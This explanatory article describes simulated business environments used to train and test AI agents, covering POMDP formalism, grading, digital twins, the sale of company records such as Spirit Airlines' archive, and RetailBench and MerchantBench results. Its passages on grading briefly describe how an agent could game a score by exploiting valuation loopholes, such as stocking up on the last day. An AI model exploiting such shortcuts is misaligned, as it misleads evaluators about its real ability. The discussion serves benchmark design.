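# Simulated business environments for training and testing AI agents

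## What a simulated business is and how an agent is tested in one

A simulated business environment is software that holds the state of a business, changes that state in response to what an AI agent does, and scores the result. The agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It might look up stock levels, place orders, set prices or answer customers. Researchers use these environments to compare and train models. The simulated businesses of 2025 and 2026 include a vending machine, a supermarket, a software company and a cross-border wholesale shop. Some contain real sales records, and others consist entirely of rules and invented data.

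### A small example

A simulated business could be a kiosk that sells one kind of cheese. It buys each cheese for €5, sells it for €10, pays €8 a day in rent, and opens with four cheeses and €100. The software stores these facts and the number of customers who will want a cheese each day, which is seven in this example. Together they make up the state of the business. The number of customers is hidden from the agent.

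The agent has five tools. Three are read-only and return the stock, the cash balance and past sales. The fourth places an order, which costs money at once and brings the goods the next morning. The fifth ends the day.

On the first morning, the agent orders four cheeses to replace the four it expects to sell, then ends its turn with €80. The program then simulates the day. Seven customers arrive and four of them buy a cheese, which brings in €40, and the agent pays €8 in rent. The next morning, the agent can see that it has €112, four newly delivered cheeses and a record of four sales.

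That record is easy to misread because a shop observes its sales, which equal the smaller of demand and stock, as *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a paper on inventory decisions, explains. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) gives an example with the same number as the kiosk: sales of four mean a demand of four if stock was left over, but only "at least four" if the shop sold out. An agent that takes four for the true demand will keep ordering and selling four, which will seem to confirm its estimate every evening. It will earn €12 a day after rent, whereas ordering seven cheeses would earn €27. To find this out, it has to order more than its records seem to justify and risk having unsold cheese.

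After, say, thirty days, the grader turns the outcome into a score. A common choice is net worth, meaning cash plus the value of unsold stock, so the builders have to decide how to value that stock. If the kiosk's grader counted it at full cost, an agent could fill its shelves on the last day without lowering its score. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated supermarket, reduces the value of each item in a straight line over its shelf life, so a €5 cheese halfway to its expiry date would count for €2.50. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated cross-border shop, counts unsold stock at a discounted salvage value.

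A run is one complete pass from the opening state to the end of the simulation, or to bankruptcy. The model also needs a harness, the software that carries out its tool calls, returns the results and keeps some memory of earlier days. Environments differ in how they treat time. In RetailBench, the date moves only when the agent calls the tool that ends the day, so the agent can make as many enquiries as it likes beforehand. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which simulates an online store, covers one year in 8,760 hourly steps and gives the agent a turn every twelve hours.

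### The formal version

Most builders describe their environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decision-making with hidden information. Zhang and colleagues write theirs as a set of six parts, (S, A, O, T, Ω, R). For the kiosk they would be:

- **S**, the states: every possible combination of stock, cash, pending orders and true demand.
- **A**, the actions: the tool calls the agent can make.
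- **O**, the observations: everything a tool can return, such as "four sold".
- **T**, the transition rule: how the state changes after an action, including everything that happens overnight.
- **Ω**, the observation rule: which part of the state a given tool call reveals.
- **R**, the reward: the number that the grader computes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The software is Markov because its state contains everything relevant, but the agent's observations are not. For example, a report of four sales means different things depending on how much stock there was. A good policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore has to use the history of observations, which is why memory matters so much in long runs and why a score measures a model together with its harness.

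The supermarket in RetailBench has a larger state than the kiosk, covering products and prices, inventory, shelf space, suppliers, demand, news and accounts, but the agent again sees only part of it. Reading tools return sales histories and supplier quotes, but never the supplier-quality scores or the parameters that determine how a news story will affect demand.

Shi and colleagues set the reward to zero at every step except the last. The objective is then J(π) = E[R(s_T)], the expected value of the store's net assets in the final state s_T when the agent follows policy π. The objective is an expected value because customers and suppliers behave partly at random, so a poor policy can do well in a single run by luck. A reward that comes only at the end also does not show which of several thousand actions earned or lost money.

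A POMDP has one decision-maker, but suppliers and customers that follow fixed rules can be part of the transition function T. When several agents pursue their own goals, the usual extension is a partially observable Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions, observations and reward. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of inventory tasks, takes this form.

### What is real and what is invented

An environment has four parts: the records it starts with, the rules by which the business changes, the counterparties (suppliers, customers, rivals and anyone else the agent deals with) and the grader. Each can be taken from real life or invented by the builders. "Built on real data" describes the records, and applies to the rules, counterparties and grader only to the extent that the builders fitted those to data too.

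RetailBench is a fairly typical mix of real and invented elements. Its 96 products, their starting prices and the daily customer traffic come from Dominick's, a collection of store-level grocery records. Zhang and colleagues used the sales in those records to calibrate the demand model, the formula that decides how much simulated customers buy. The suppliers are less realistic. Every product has five, and the builders made sure that one always has the highest quality and another the lowest price and quality.

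Real records cannot supply the rules on their own. A ledger records only what customers bought at the prices the shop charged, on days when it had stock. The agent will charge other prices and hold other stock, so the builder has to decide what would have happened. Good statistics can inform that decision, but the result is still a model. The builder also cannot read demand directly from the ledger, because the amount of demand that went unrecorded depends on how much the old management stocked.

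Counterparties can be equations, language models or real people. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent cannot see. Some graders add up money, some compare a database with the correct one, and some are language models. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark simulated consulting interviews on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication.

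### Digital twins

Companies often call a replica of a business a "digital twin". The term emerged at NASA around 2010 for a simulation that used sensor data to mirror the life of one particular vehicle. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) stays close to that strict sense, defining a twin as something that receives continuing data from its physical counterpart, can make predictions, and informs decisions about that counterpart. This two-way exchange is central to the definition, and the chapter states that a twin is more than simulation and modelling.

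*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) sets out a widely used test for digital twins, based on automated data flows. If no data flow automatically between a system and its copy, the copy is a digital model, like a design drawing of a car. If data flow automatically only from the system to the copy, it is a digital shadow, like the speed and mileage on a dashboard. If data also flow back automatically, so that changes in the copy change the system, it is a digital twin. The National Academies are less strict and allow people to carry the information in either direction. True twins are uncommon. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) sorted the manufacturing literature into these three classes and found little about true twins.

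In its loose sense, "digital twin" can mean almost any replica. Ooak Data, a firm in the growing market for company records, uses the term for an anonymised copy of a company's documents and communications. Salesforce's *Digital Twins Move from the Asset to the Enterprise* describes a virtual replica in which executives could try out strategies, but says the full version does not exist yet. The "Enterprise Digital Twin" of Yang and colleagues simulates a consultancy. The agent reads a scenario and submits one plan for staff and projects, and the program then simulates the results. Writers who distinguish digital twins from related terms do not always use the terms consistently. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) defines all three terms and chooses a shadow, but continues to use the word "twin".

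A replica made from old records is a digital model by the data-flow test, because no data pass between it and the company after the records are copied. This is partly an advantage for testing, since a live twin would change between one AI model's run and the next. But it also means that no new data come in to reveal errors in the replica. If its builders misjudged how customers respond to prices, the mistake remains until someone looks for it.

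### Closing a ticket and running a shop

Many tests of office agents have a definite end. For example, a customer asks to return a pair of shoes, the agent handles the request, and the grader checks the result. *τ-bench* gives a reward of 1 if the final database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything necessary, and 0 otherwise. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, likewise requires every check on a task to pass. It too describes its tasks as POMDPs with hidden state, so the POMDP framework does not distinguish short tasks from long ones.

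When an agent runs a business for a simulated year, there is no correct final state to compare its results with. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from 2025, began the current line of such tests. Money the agent spends in March is not available in April, and mistakes take time to show. In MerchantBench, a new order takes cash from the store immediately, but any refund or bad review comes after the agent has made many other decisions.

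A final balance of €3,000 therefore means little without a reference strategy, which is a hand-written policy run in the same environment to show what score was possible. The comparison depends heavily on what the policy is allowed to know. Pan and colleagues wrote strategies that use only information available to the agents, so their results show what an agent could have achieved. The reference policy in RetailBench can read fields inside the simulator that the agents cannot. Some of its lead over them therefore comes from that extra information, and even a perfect agent might not match it.

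### Why simulate, and since when

Pan and colleagues give the main reasons not to start with a live business. A model's errors can waste real capital, mislead customers or break regulations, and nobody can undo the losses. A real market also keeps changing, so fifteen models tested in turn would not face the same conditions. In a simulation, each model can start with the same stock and suppliers and, if the builders fix the random seed that determines the program's chance draws, face the same underlying conditions. This control is incomplete because runs diverge once agents act differently, and a customer simulated by a language model replies to whatever the agent wrote. Builders can also switch off one mechanism at a time to see what it contributes. Companies also use simulations to find problems in their own agents. Salesforce reports that its engineers tried out a voice agent on simulated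 calls before launch and found that it struggled with regional dialects and with people talking over each other.

Trainers of human managers gave much the same reasons for using simulations decades ago. Faria and Schumacher (1984), in *The Use of Decision Simulations in Management Training Programs*, list the chance to learn without suffering the consequences of wrong decisions and the compression of years of business into a day. They trace business games back to *Kriegspiel*, a nineteenth-century German war game. In 1955 the RAND Corporation produced Monopologs, whose players managed inventory in a simplified version of the US Air Force supply system. The first widely known business game followed in 1956, for the American Management Association. Five teams ran competing firms in a one-product industry and made quarterly decisions on price, production, research and marketing.

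The Beer Game, which agents now play too, dates from the same years. *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) traces it to the puzzle of why a General Electric appliance factory in Kentucky alternated between working around the clock and laying off half its staff. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated the problem by hand in a notebook, using each week's inventory, backlog and production rate to decide how production should change the following week. He found that the system produced such swings even when customers' demand was constant. MIT used the simulation as a class exercise from 1958. The game gained costs, and the goal of minimising them, in 1969, its beer theme in 1973 and its name in 1984.

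In the version by Yang and colleagues, the agent is the retailer at the end of a chain of four firms. Orders take a week to travel up the chain and goods take two weeks to come down. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a week and each unit of unmet demand costs 1. Demand jumps from 100 to 400 units in week 2, and the score is the total cost over 25 weeks. The other three firms follow equations. In the basic equation, a firm's order is the sum of the demand it has just observed, the gap between its target stock and its actual stock, and its backlog. A firm with a target of 400, no stock and a backlog of 50 that observes demand of 400 will order 850, over twice what its customers asked for. As firms up the chain repeat this, one jump in demand turns into large swings.

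### Fidelity and validity

Faria and Schumacher also listed the drawbacks of business games, among them "how real the game is". Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches real businesses, and it has three forms. Fidelity of records means the price lists, ledgers and messages resemble real ones. Fidelity of behaviour means customers, suppliers and rivals respond as real ones would, for instance to a price rise. Fidelity of outcomes means a set of decisions leads to about the same sales, profits or failures as it would in a real business.

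An environment can have one of these without the others. Suppose somebody builds a simulation of the cheese kiosk from its real ledger, which shows four sales every day, and sets demand at four. If the builder tests the simulation by replaying the old owner's habit of stocking four, it reproduces the historical sales exactly. But if an agent orders seven a day, three cheeses will go unsold every day in the simulation, although the real kiosk would have sold all seven. Matching past outcomes is weak evidence that a simulation can predict the results of decisions nobody made at the time, which are the decisions a better agent would make.

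A score is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The National Academies use the related term "validation" for checking how accurately a model represents the world for its intended uses, and "verification" for checking that the code correctly solves the model's equations. An environment could pass both checks and still produce an invalid score. For example, if the kiosk's supplier drops its price to €4 on the last day but the grader still values leftover cheese at €5, an agent can gain €1 on each cheese it buys that day and leaves unsold. Pan and colleagues note more generally that a realistic world does not rule out such shortcuts. Their remedy is to check that intended behaviour scores higher than deliberate neglect and misuse.

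A crude simulation can also give a valid score if the score is used to support only a narrow claim. The Beer Game barely resembles a real brewery's supply chain, but it is a reasonable test of whether an agent can order steadily when deliveries are slow. Zhang and colleagues make a similarly limited claim for RetailBench, describing it as a stress test of long-run behaviour and not as a way to forecast a real store's finances. An agent that does well in a simulated shop may not do well in a real one. The difference in performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap, and measuring it directly means giving the same agent a real shop to run.

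## Company records as raw material: OOAK and the Spirit Airlines sale

Developers can buy real company records to use in a simulated business, and in 2026 this became a sizeable trade. AI laboratories want examples of office work that never appeared on the public internet, and companies hold years of emails, chat messages, orders and project files. OOAK, a start-up that licenses such records and turns them into tasks for agents, has described its process in some detail. The sale of Spirit Airlines' archive to Google went through a bankruptcy court, so many of its terms are public.

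### How OOAK makes a task

OOAK, which formerly traded as Ooak Data, has offices in Paris and San Francisco. It grew out of an unsuccessful pitch to OpenAI. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that around the start of 2024 Pierre-Louis Vouteau, now OOAK's chief executive, proposed an AI tutor for his education company. OpenAI was more interested in the company's maths problems and eventually bought them to train its models. The problems came with answers, so researchers could check a model's work. Vouteau reasoned that company records offer a similar check, because they show what people tried to do and how it turned out.

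OOAK first licenses a company's records. It told Shao that it typically deals with firms of 50 to 500 employees and pays $50,000 to $1 million a deal, or more for especially rare data. By its own count, about 70 organisations have signed, including law firms, finance firms and scientific laboratories. Dina's *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (2026) reports that it wants 200 by June 2027. The company does not name its customers. Its headline revenue figure is over $100 million a year, which implies a little over $8 million a month. It calculated this by averaging two months' revenue and multiplying by twelve, and Business Quarter's *OOAK commercialises corporate data for AI* (2026) points out that the result differs from revenue over a completed year.

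Each supplier then decides which records OOAK may see, and OOAK uses read-only access to copy correspondence and project files directly from the tools that employees use. Most of these copies are one-off extracts (Butcher, 2026, *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR*), so they are digital twins only in the loose sense.

OOAK then de-identifies the records by removing or replacing details that would reveal the people or companies in them. Its software gives each person the same substitute name in every tool. A buyer called Marta Ruiz might become Anna Berg in email threads, project tickets and file metadata. If she had a different false name in each tool, nobody could tell that the person who queried an invoice on Monday was the one who approved it on Thursday. OOAK's staff then review each dataset for identifying details that the software missed. The supplier can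 inspect a sample and must approve the release before any data go to a laboratory.

OOAK still has to turn the records into tasks. An order may be in a purchasing system, the discussion of it in email and the delivery in a warehouse log. OOAK links these records into networks, which Butcher calls knowledge graphs, and uses them to reconstruct a piece of work. Le Fil IA's *OOAK reconstitue des situations de travail d'entreprises pour entraîner les agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news story, gives restocking and delivery discrepancies as examples. The agent has to find the relevant facts in several tools and make a decision, which the laboratory compares with what really happened.

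Ooak Data said on its earlier website that it calibrated its tasks on the latest models to "expose weaknesses, not confirm strengths". That is sensible for training, since a model learns little from tasks it always completes. But it also means the tasks are not a random sample of office work, so a 40% pass rate, for example, would not show that a model can do 40% of the work in the firms that supplied the records.

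A language model could write a fictional company's emails for far less than $50,000. In a February 2026 essay, Ooak Data argues that the quality of such data is limited because the model cannot include patterns it has never seen. In another essay, it argues that generated records cannot replicate the inconsistency, ambiguity, implicit context and access controls of real ones. The argument is plausible, but the essays' evidence is mostly indirect. They cite low scores by older agents, including a GPT-4 agent that completed 14% of a set of web tasks in 2023. Those scores show that the agents were weak, but not that real company records would have helped more than invented ones. The February essay also cites a case in which 500 examples generated by GPT-4 greatly improved a smaller model.

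OOAK has started running its own tests on records before recommending them to a laboratory. It trains a small model on a set of records and checks whether the model's scores improve. Better scores would show that the records are useful for whatever the test measures, which may differ from real office work.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026 and put its internal records up for auction. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that examined the court papers, lists about 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams records and 667,563 IT support tickets. The lot also included 516 code repositories, records of 763,391 flights and 7.25 billion observations of airlines' fares. Spirit held back its customer profiles, loyalty accounts and complaints, along with 15.8 million customer chat sessions and 30.9 million call recordings.

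Google won the auction on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. The backup bidder was Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, at $7.5 million. The aviation magazine Airways, citing a declaration by Spirit's investment banker, reported that Mercor had offered $10 million on condition that it could de-identify the data with its own tools. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's offer, which gave that work to a third party at Google's expense.

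A third bidder, micro1, offered $12.5 million in September. The firm began by helping companies hire engineers and now supplies training data and simulated environments. According to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, micro1 promised to exclude sensitive employment material, store the records in the United States, destroy raw employment records after processing, and give an independent reviewer 1% of the de-identified data to check. It would then pass the data on only to "named AI-laboratory customers", although it named none in its filing. The consumer privacy ombudsman in the case, Lucy Thomson, said she would need more time to investigate micro1 if the court considered it as a buyer.

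By then the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA had objected to the sale to Google. Hong (2026) quotes the union's complaint that the "privacy architecture of this transaction is consumer-facing". But the August schedule included records on 175,658 employees, going back to 1986, with payroll data and 148,018 tax forms. PPC Land noted that the de-identification clause referred to information that someone could associate with "a consumer", and that employees are not consumers when they use their employer's email. The pilots' union argued that some safety records should stay confidential even after de-identification. Consumer privacy advocates also filed objections, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal.

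Google agreed to narrower terms. According to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), it gave up employees' health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. Smalley also reports that Google promised not to try to re-identify anyone and accepted a review of the de-identified data by an independent assessor chosen in collaboration with the union. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* describes a slightly different check, in which the de-identification contractor cannot certify the data until the reviewer has examined the contractor's own assessment of the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees.

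On 10 November, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA announced that it and its allies had withdrawn their objections. The union called the outcome an "historic win" in *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). A week later, it filed a notice making its withdrawal conditional on a court order that substantially matched the agreed terms. On 17 November, Judge Sean Lane orally approved Google's $10 million purchase and found that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law. EconoTimes reported the next day in *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) that the written order was still to come.

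Google's lawyers told the ombudsman that the de-identified records would train AI models, and a spokesperson told Axios that they could help improve "our products and AI models" (*Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a plan to build a simulated airline. Airways magazine's own interpretation is that the surviving links between records could help Google train or test tools that piece together how a team handled a task. Google could also train a model directly on the text, without building an environment.

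### Other buyers and sellers

Data firms say they will spend far more than Google's $10 million. In October, micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data over twelve months, with financing from Citi and Hercules Capital. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) describes three levels of payment: more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work across several teams, and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. The firm wants operating procedures, customer records, project histories and records of how teams make decisions.

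Companies that are closing down sell their data at the cheaper end of the market. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind up their affairs, has handled nearly 100 such sales in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to a Forbes report summarised in Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. Shao found no reliable average price for a failed company's data, since the public figures mix completed deals with offers and advertised rates. It is also unclear how long demand will last, because laboratories may need to buy fewer examples if their models get better at applying what they learn from one kind of task to similar ones.

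### The privacy case and the sellers' replies

People wrote the messages in these archives to their colleagues. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to sales of start-ups' chat logs, saying, "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people." When Butcher asked about privacy, Vouteau said that OOAK and its customers are interested in how people do their work, not in who does it.

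That answer addresses only what the buyers want. A firm of 50 people may have one head of finance. Anyone who knows the firm can recognise her from the questions she answers, even under a substitute name, and then follow that name through every email and ticket. This is possible because the substitute names are consistent, which is also what makes the records useful. The Spirit agreement had the same tension because it required the contractor to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that links between records had to survive processing. The flight attendants' union argued that someone could use those links to reconstruct information about individuals or small groups, according to Captain Compliance's *Google Bids $10 Million for Spirit Airlines’ Internal Data to Train AI*.

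Checking a sample can catch some of these problems. If one in a million of Spirit's 600 million emails and Teams records still contained an employee's name after processing, there would be 600 such records, and a 1% sample would contain about six. A reviewer who found them could send the data back. But a message saying that a station manager is on leave after surgery contains no name. It identifies the manager only when combined with a roster that shows who was absent, and a reviewer who reads messages one at a time would miss the connection.

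OOAK anonymises the data with its own models, and its supplier approves the result. Both earn money if the release goes ahead. Spirit's records will go through an outside contractor and an independent assessor, a stronger arrangement that was made only because unions and lawmakers objected. Constantin reports that micro1's general programme removes personal information "when relevant" and may rewrite some datasets synthetically to weaken their connection with the originals.

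Google told its critics that it would receive no personal information because a third party would scrub the data first. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, found this hard to reconcile with two competition cases in which Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals, arguing that true anonymisation is close to impossible. Search logs differ from office emails, but both contain a lot of free text in which people mention themselves and others. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that a promise not to re-identify people is supposed to apply to whoever holds the data, but that someone always finds a way to connect the pieces when a dataset is copied, licensed or breached. The August agreement allowed Google to pass the data on to others who accepted the same restriction, whereas the November terms require Google to keep it confidential.

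The August agreement used California's definition of de-identified data and, for health information, a federal rule. PPC Land contrasts these standards with guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in July 2026. Under those guidelines, data are not anonymous if a relevant party could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, even without isolating that person's record. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap argue in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks* that the sale exposed gaps in how US bankruptcy law protects privacy, particularly for employees.

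A company's consent also does not cover everyone who appears in its records. Business Quarter notes that these records may contain clients' confidential information and material that third parties have rights to. This is awkward for OOAK, because its suppliers include law firms. Shao describes an approval process in which the supplier has a say, but does not mention any role for the supplier's employees or clients.

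### Grading an agent against what happened

Dina reports that OOAK's environments let laboratories check an agent's results "against what actually happened". Vouteau gives the example of an inventory order linked to records that show whether the goods reached a warehouse. This way of grading is attractive because nobody has to write a model answer, and the score does not depend on a language model's opinion of the agent's work. How widely it can be used depends on what the agent does.

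Suppose a wholesaler is waiting for 400 water filters, due on Friday 14 March. On Wednesday morning the supplier emails to say that they will be a week late. The wholesaler has 90 filters left and sells 30 a day. Its buyer asks the supplier to send half the order by courier, the supplier agrees for an extra €300, and the warehouse logs 200 filters arriving on Friday and the other 200 a week later. To turn this into a task, the builder restores the records to Wednesday morning, hides everything that happened later, and asks the agent to deal with the delay.

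Even the first step takes care, because a copy of the purchasing system made a year later will show the order as "received in full", which reveals part of the outcome. The builder needs old versions of each record, or has to work out what each one contained on that Wednesday. Software repositories preserve old versions unusually well. Spirit's included 372,585 timestamped changes with their full history, so a builder could restore the code as it stood at almost any point.

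Some questions in the filter task have answers that do not depend on what the agent does next. The agent should find that the stock will run out at the end of Friday, and that the late order is the one from this supplier, not a similar one from last month. A grader can check both findings against the records. If the agent then asks for half the order by courier, as the buyer did, the grader can reasonably use the supplier's real reply and the real deliveries.

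But the agent may write to a different supplier and ask for 200 filters by Friday. The wholesaler never sent that message, so no reply to it exists. The second supplier might have had plenty of filters, had none, or wanted twice the price. The first supplier's delivery of 200 filters on Friday doesn't show how the second would have responded.

If the agent departs from the record, the builder could mark it wrong, but that would reward imitation and penalise every decision better than the buyer's. An expert or a language model could judge whether the message was sensible, but the score would then be an opinion about the decision rather than a comparison with its outcome. A language model could instead write the second supplier's reply, so that the task continues with an invented counterparty. The builder could also keep only tasks in which the agent's choices cannot change the answer, such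 as matching an invoice to a delivery. That would make the scores more reliable but leave out much of what a manager does. Shao, Dina and Butcher do not explain which of these approaches OOAK uses.

A large archive helps a little, because staff will have handled similar cases in different ways. It might contain 100 late deliveries. In 80 of them, the buyer pressed the original supplier, and the goods came in time in 40 cases (50%). In the other 20, the buyer switched suppliers, and the goods came in time in 15 (75%). But the buyers may have switched only when they already knew that another supplier had stock, in which case an agent that always switched would do worse than 75%. Simulated shops built from sales records have a similar problem, because the records don't show what would have sold at prices nobody charged, so they use a demand model to estimate it.

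The answer to a maths problem is the same however a student reaches it, but a recorded business outcome is the result of one course of action and some luck. If the courier's van had broken down, the same request would have left the shelf empty, and a grader that checked only the delivery would have marked a good decision as a bad one. Code is closer to maths, because if the old software still runs, a builder can run it to test an agent's bug fix, even one that no Spirit engineer tried. There is no equivalent way to test how a supplier would have responded to a different request.

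### What the records leave out

An archive lacks replies that were never written because events took another course, and it also lacks what people did or knew but didn't record. The buyer may have phoned the supplier before she wrote the email, or known from experience that this supplier's "one week" usually means two. The archive shows that she asked for a courier, but not why. An agent without the same knowledge might make a reasonable choice and receive a low score for it. Ooak Data acknowledges the general difficulty in its essays, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article on how "tribal knowledge", which people keep to themselves, creates hidden dependencies in organisations.

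This gap also affects which tasks a builder can make. Builders can easily reconstruct work done in writing, but not work settled by phone or on the shop floor. Buyers add to the imbalance when they choose suppliers. micro1, for example, looks for firms with more than 30 employees, established documentation and material in English. An agent could therefore do well in these environments and still be poorly prepared for a firm that writes little down.

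There were good reasons for the exclusions in Spirit's case, but they remove whole parts of the business. Without the customer chats and call recordings, the archive contains employees' discussions of passengers' problems but little of what passengers said in those chats and calls. A builder simulating a customer service desk would have to invent most of the callers. The safety and disciplinary records that Google gave up would have shown how the airline dealt with some of its most serious mistakes.

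De-identification takes away smaller details. Ooak Data's website said that it transformed names, dates and proprietary content while keeping the structure and relationships of the original. Whether a task still makes sense afterward depends on the method. In the filter example, the delivery is still a week late if the software moves every date by the same number of days, but if it moves each date separately, the filters might appear to arrive before anyone ordered them. Even a uniform shift can put the Christmas rush in May and, unless it is a multiple of seven days, turn a Friday into a Sunday. Substitute company names also remove useful information, since an agent in a real office could use what it knows about a well-known supplier. But they help with testing by making it harder for a model to recall what happened from news reports. Experts interviewed for Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale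 Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* questioned how useful Spirit's data would be if the privacy process removed too much.

Many of the archives on sale come from companies that failed. A closed company has no future business to protect, so it can sell nearly everything. A complete archive is more useful for reconstructing work that crossed several departments. But if a grader treats the company's past decisions as correct, an agent may learn to repeat the ones that ruined it. Records from the last months are likely to be especially unusual, because suppliers ask for payment in advance and experienced staff leave. Spirit filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2025, more than eight months before it stopped flying. Its emails go back to 2018, so a builder could leave that period out.

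The bias is more serious for some tasks than for others. An airline can fail because of its fares and fuel costs even though its mechanics order the right parts, so an agent can learn to order parts from its records with little harm. Learning pricing from the same records is much riskier. OOAK's suppliers seem to be mostly operating businesses, which avoids the worst of this problem, but their records do not show whether a decision that looked successful at the time will turn out well later.

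## RetailBench and MerchantBench: shops grounded in retail data

Sales histories are narrower than the company archives that OOAK and Spirit sold. They contain little about how people worked, but they list thousands of prices and the sales that followed, so a builder can use them to estimate how customers would respond to an agent. RetailBench and MerchantBench both use sales histories this way.

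### What each shop contains

RetailBench's grocery records come from one store of Dominick's, a Chicago chain, and run from June 1991 to December 1995. Zhang and colleagues chose the products with the most complete records, in 20 categories from beer to toothpaste. They added the text of real Amazon reviews, which were about other products, and news stories they adapted from financial articles with a language model's help.

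MerchantBench's online store resells goods from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace in China. Shi and colleagues collected data on 98,843 products from 36,576 suppliers, including each product's daily order counts from June 2025 to May 2026. The store holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, the program buys it from the supplier, who ships it.

| | RetailBench | MerchantBench |
|---|---|---|
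| Real | Products, past prices and sales, daily customer numbers, review texts | Products, supplier profiles, daily orders, daily market reports |
| Fitted to data | Each product's appeal and price sensitivity, wholesale cost levels | Rates of refunds, bad reviews, delays and supplier price changes |
| Invented or set by rule | Supplier quality, returns, the effects of news, rent | Suppliers' stock levels, length of disruptions, effects of store rating and listing age |
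| Source not stated | | Price elasticities |

### RetailBench's results

The agent starts with 30,000 in cash, pays 600 a day in rent and can put 40 products on the shelf. It has tools for checking stock, past sales, supplier quotes, customer ratings, return rates and news. It can also run code, keep notes, order goods, change prices, rearrange the shelf and end the day. A full run lasts 180 days. The grader's results include final net worth, days survived, units sold, and the shares of goods that customers returned or that expired.

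Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in up to three harnesses and published each model's best run, judged first by how long it lasted. Only two models lasted the full 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121, both less than the opening cash. Kimi-K2.6 lasted 130 days, and the other four lasted between 58 and 73 days.

Those last four results are worse than they look, because a store that never bought or sold anything would last about 60 days. Rent alone would use up its opening cash in 50 days, and the reference policy's run ends after ten consecutive days of negative funds. GLM-5.1's best run lasted 60 days and Grok-4.3's lasted 58.

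### The oracle

The reference policy, which Zhang and colleagues call an oracle, is a fixed set of rules that ended with a net worth of 131,510. Before the store opens, it picks the two products in each category that made the most profit in the past. It then orders from the supplier with the highest quality score, charges the past price with the highest average profit, and reorders when stock falls to six times the expected demand.

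Before rent and excluding opening cash, GPT-5.5 made about 102,000 from trading and the oracle about 210,000, or roughly twice as much. The oracle also sold about twice as many units. Its final net worth was over five times GPT-5.5's because both stores paid the same 108,000 in rent, which took a much larger share of GPT-5.5's earnings.

Some of the oracle's lead came from hidden information, namely the supplier-quality scores and the exact effect of each news story. The oracle also benefited from tuning. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings, such as two products per category, by trying a range of values in the simulator. They say it is neither an optimal policy nor directly comparable with the agents.

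But the agents also neglected information they could see. The oracle acted on 38 products a day, while the selected agent runs averaged between one and eight. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most attentive model, took no recent action on about a third of the products that were selling best or had run out.

Supplier quality is a less clear case, because agents had to judge it from return rates and ratings. Across all agent runs, they chose the best supplier for 21.5% of order lines, slightly above the 20% expected from choosing at random among five. They chose the cheapest for 55.6%. Running the oracle's rules with return rates in place of the hidden scores would show how much the oracle gained from those scores, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing this.

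Their measure of pricing is less informative. It is the average gap between an agent's prices and the most profitable past prices, which was 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 2.0% for the oracle. The oracle sets its prices by almost the same formula as the measure, so its gap was bound to be small.

### MerchantBench's results

The MerchantBench agent begins its year with RMB 2,000 in cash, a deposit of RMB 1,000 and room for 50 listings. Its 26 tools let it search the catalogue, read market reports, change its listings and prices, follow orders and keep notes. The grader adds up cash, the deposit, money tied up in orders and money that customers owe.

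Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, while Hermes adds code execution, planning and more elaborate memory. For comparison, three people who had never run an online shop each played the whole simulated year through a dashboard over five days. The researchers also wrote a simple rule that removes listings with supplier problems or a week without sales, then replaces them using keywords from the market report.

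| Operator | Final net assets (RMB) | Orders | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% |
| Simple rule | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% |

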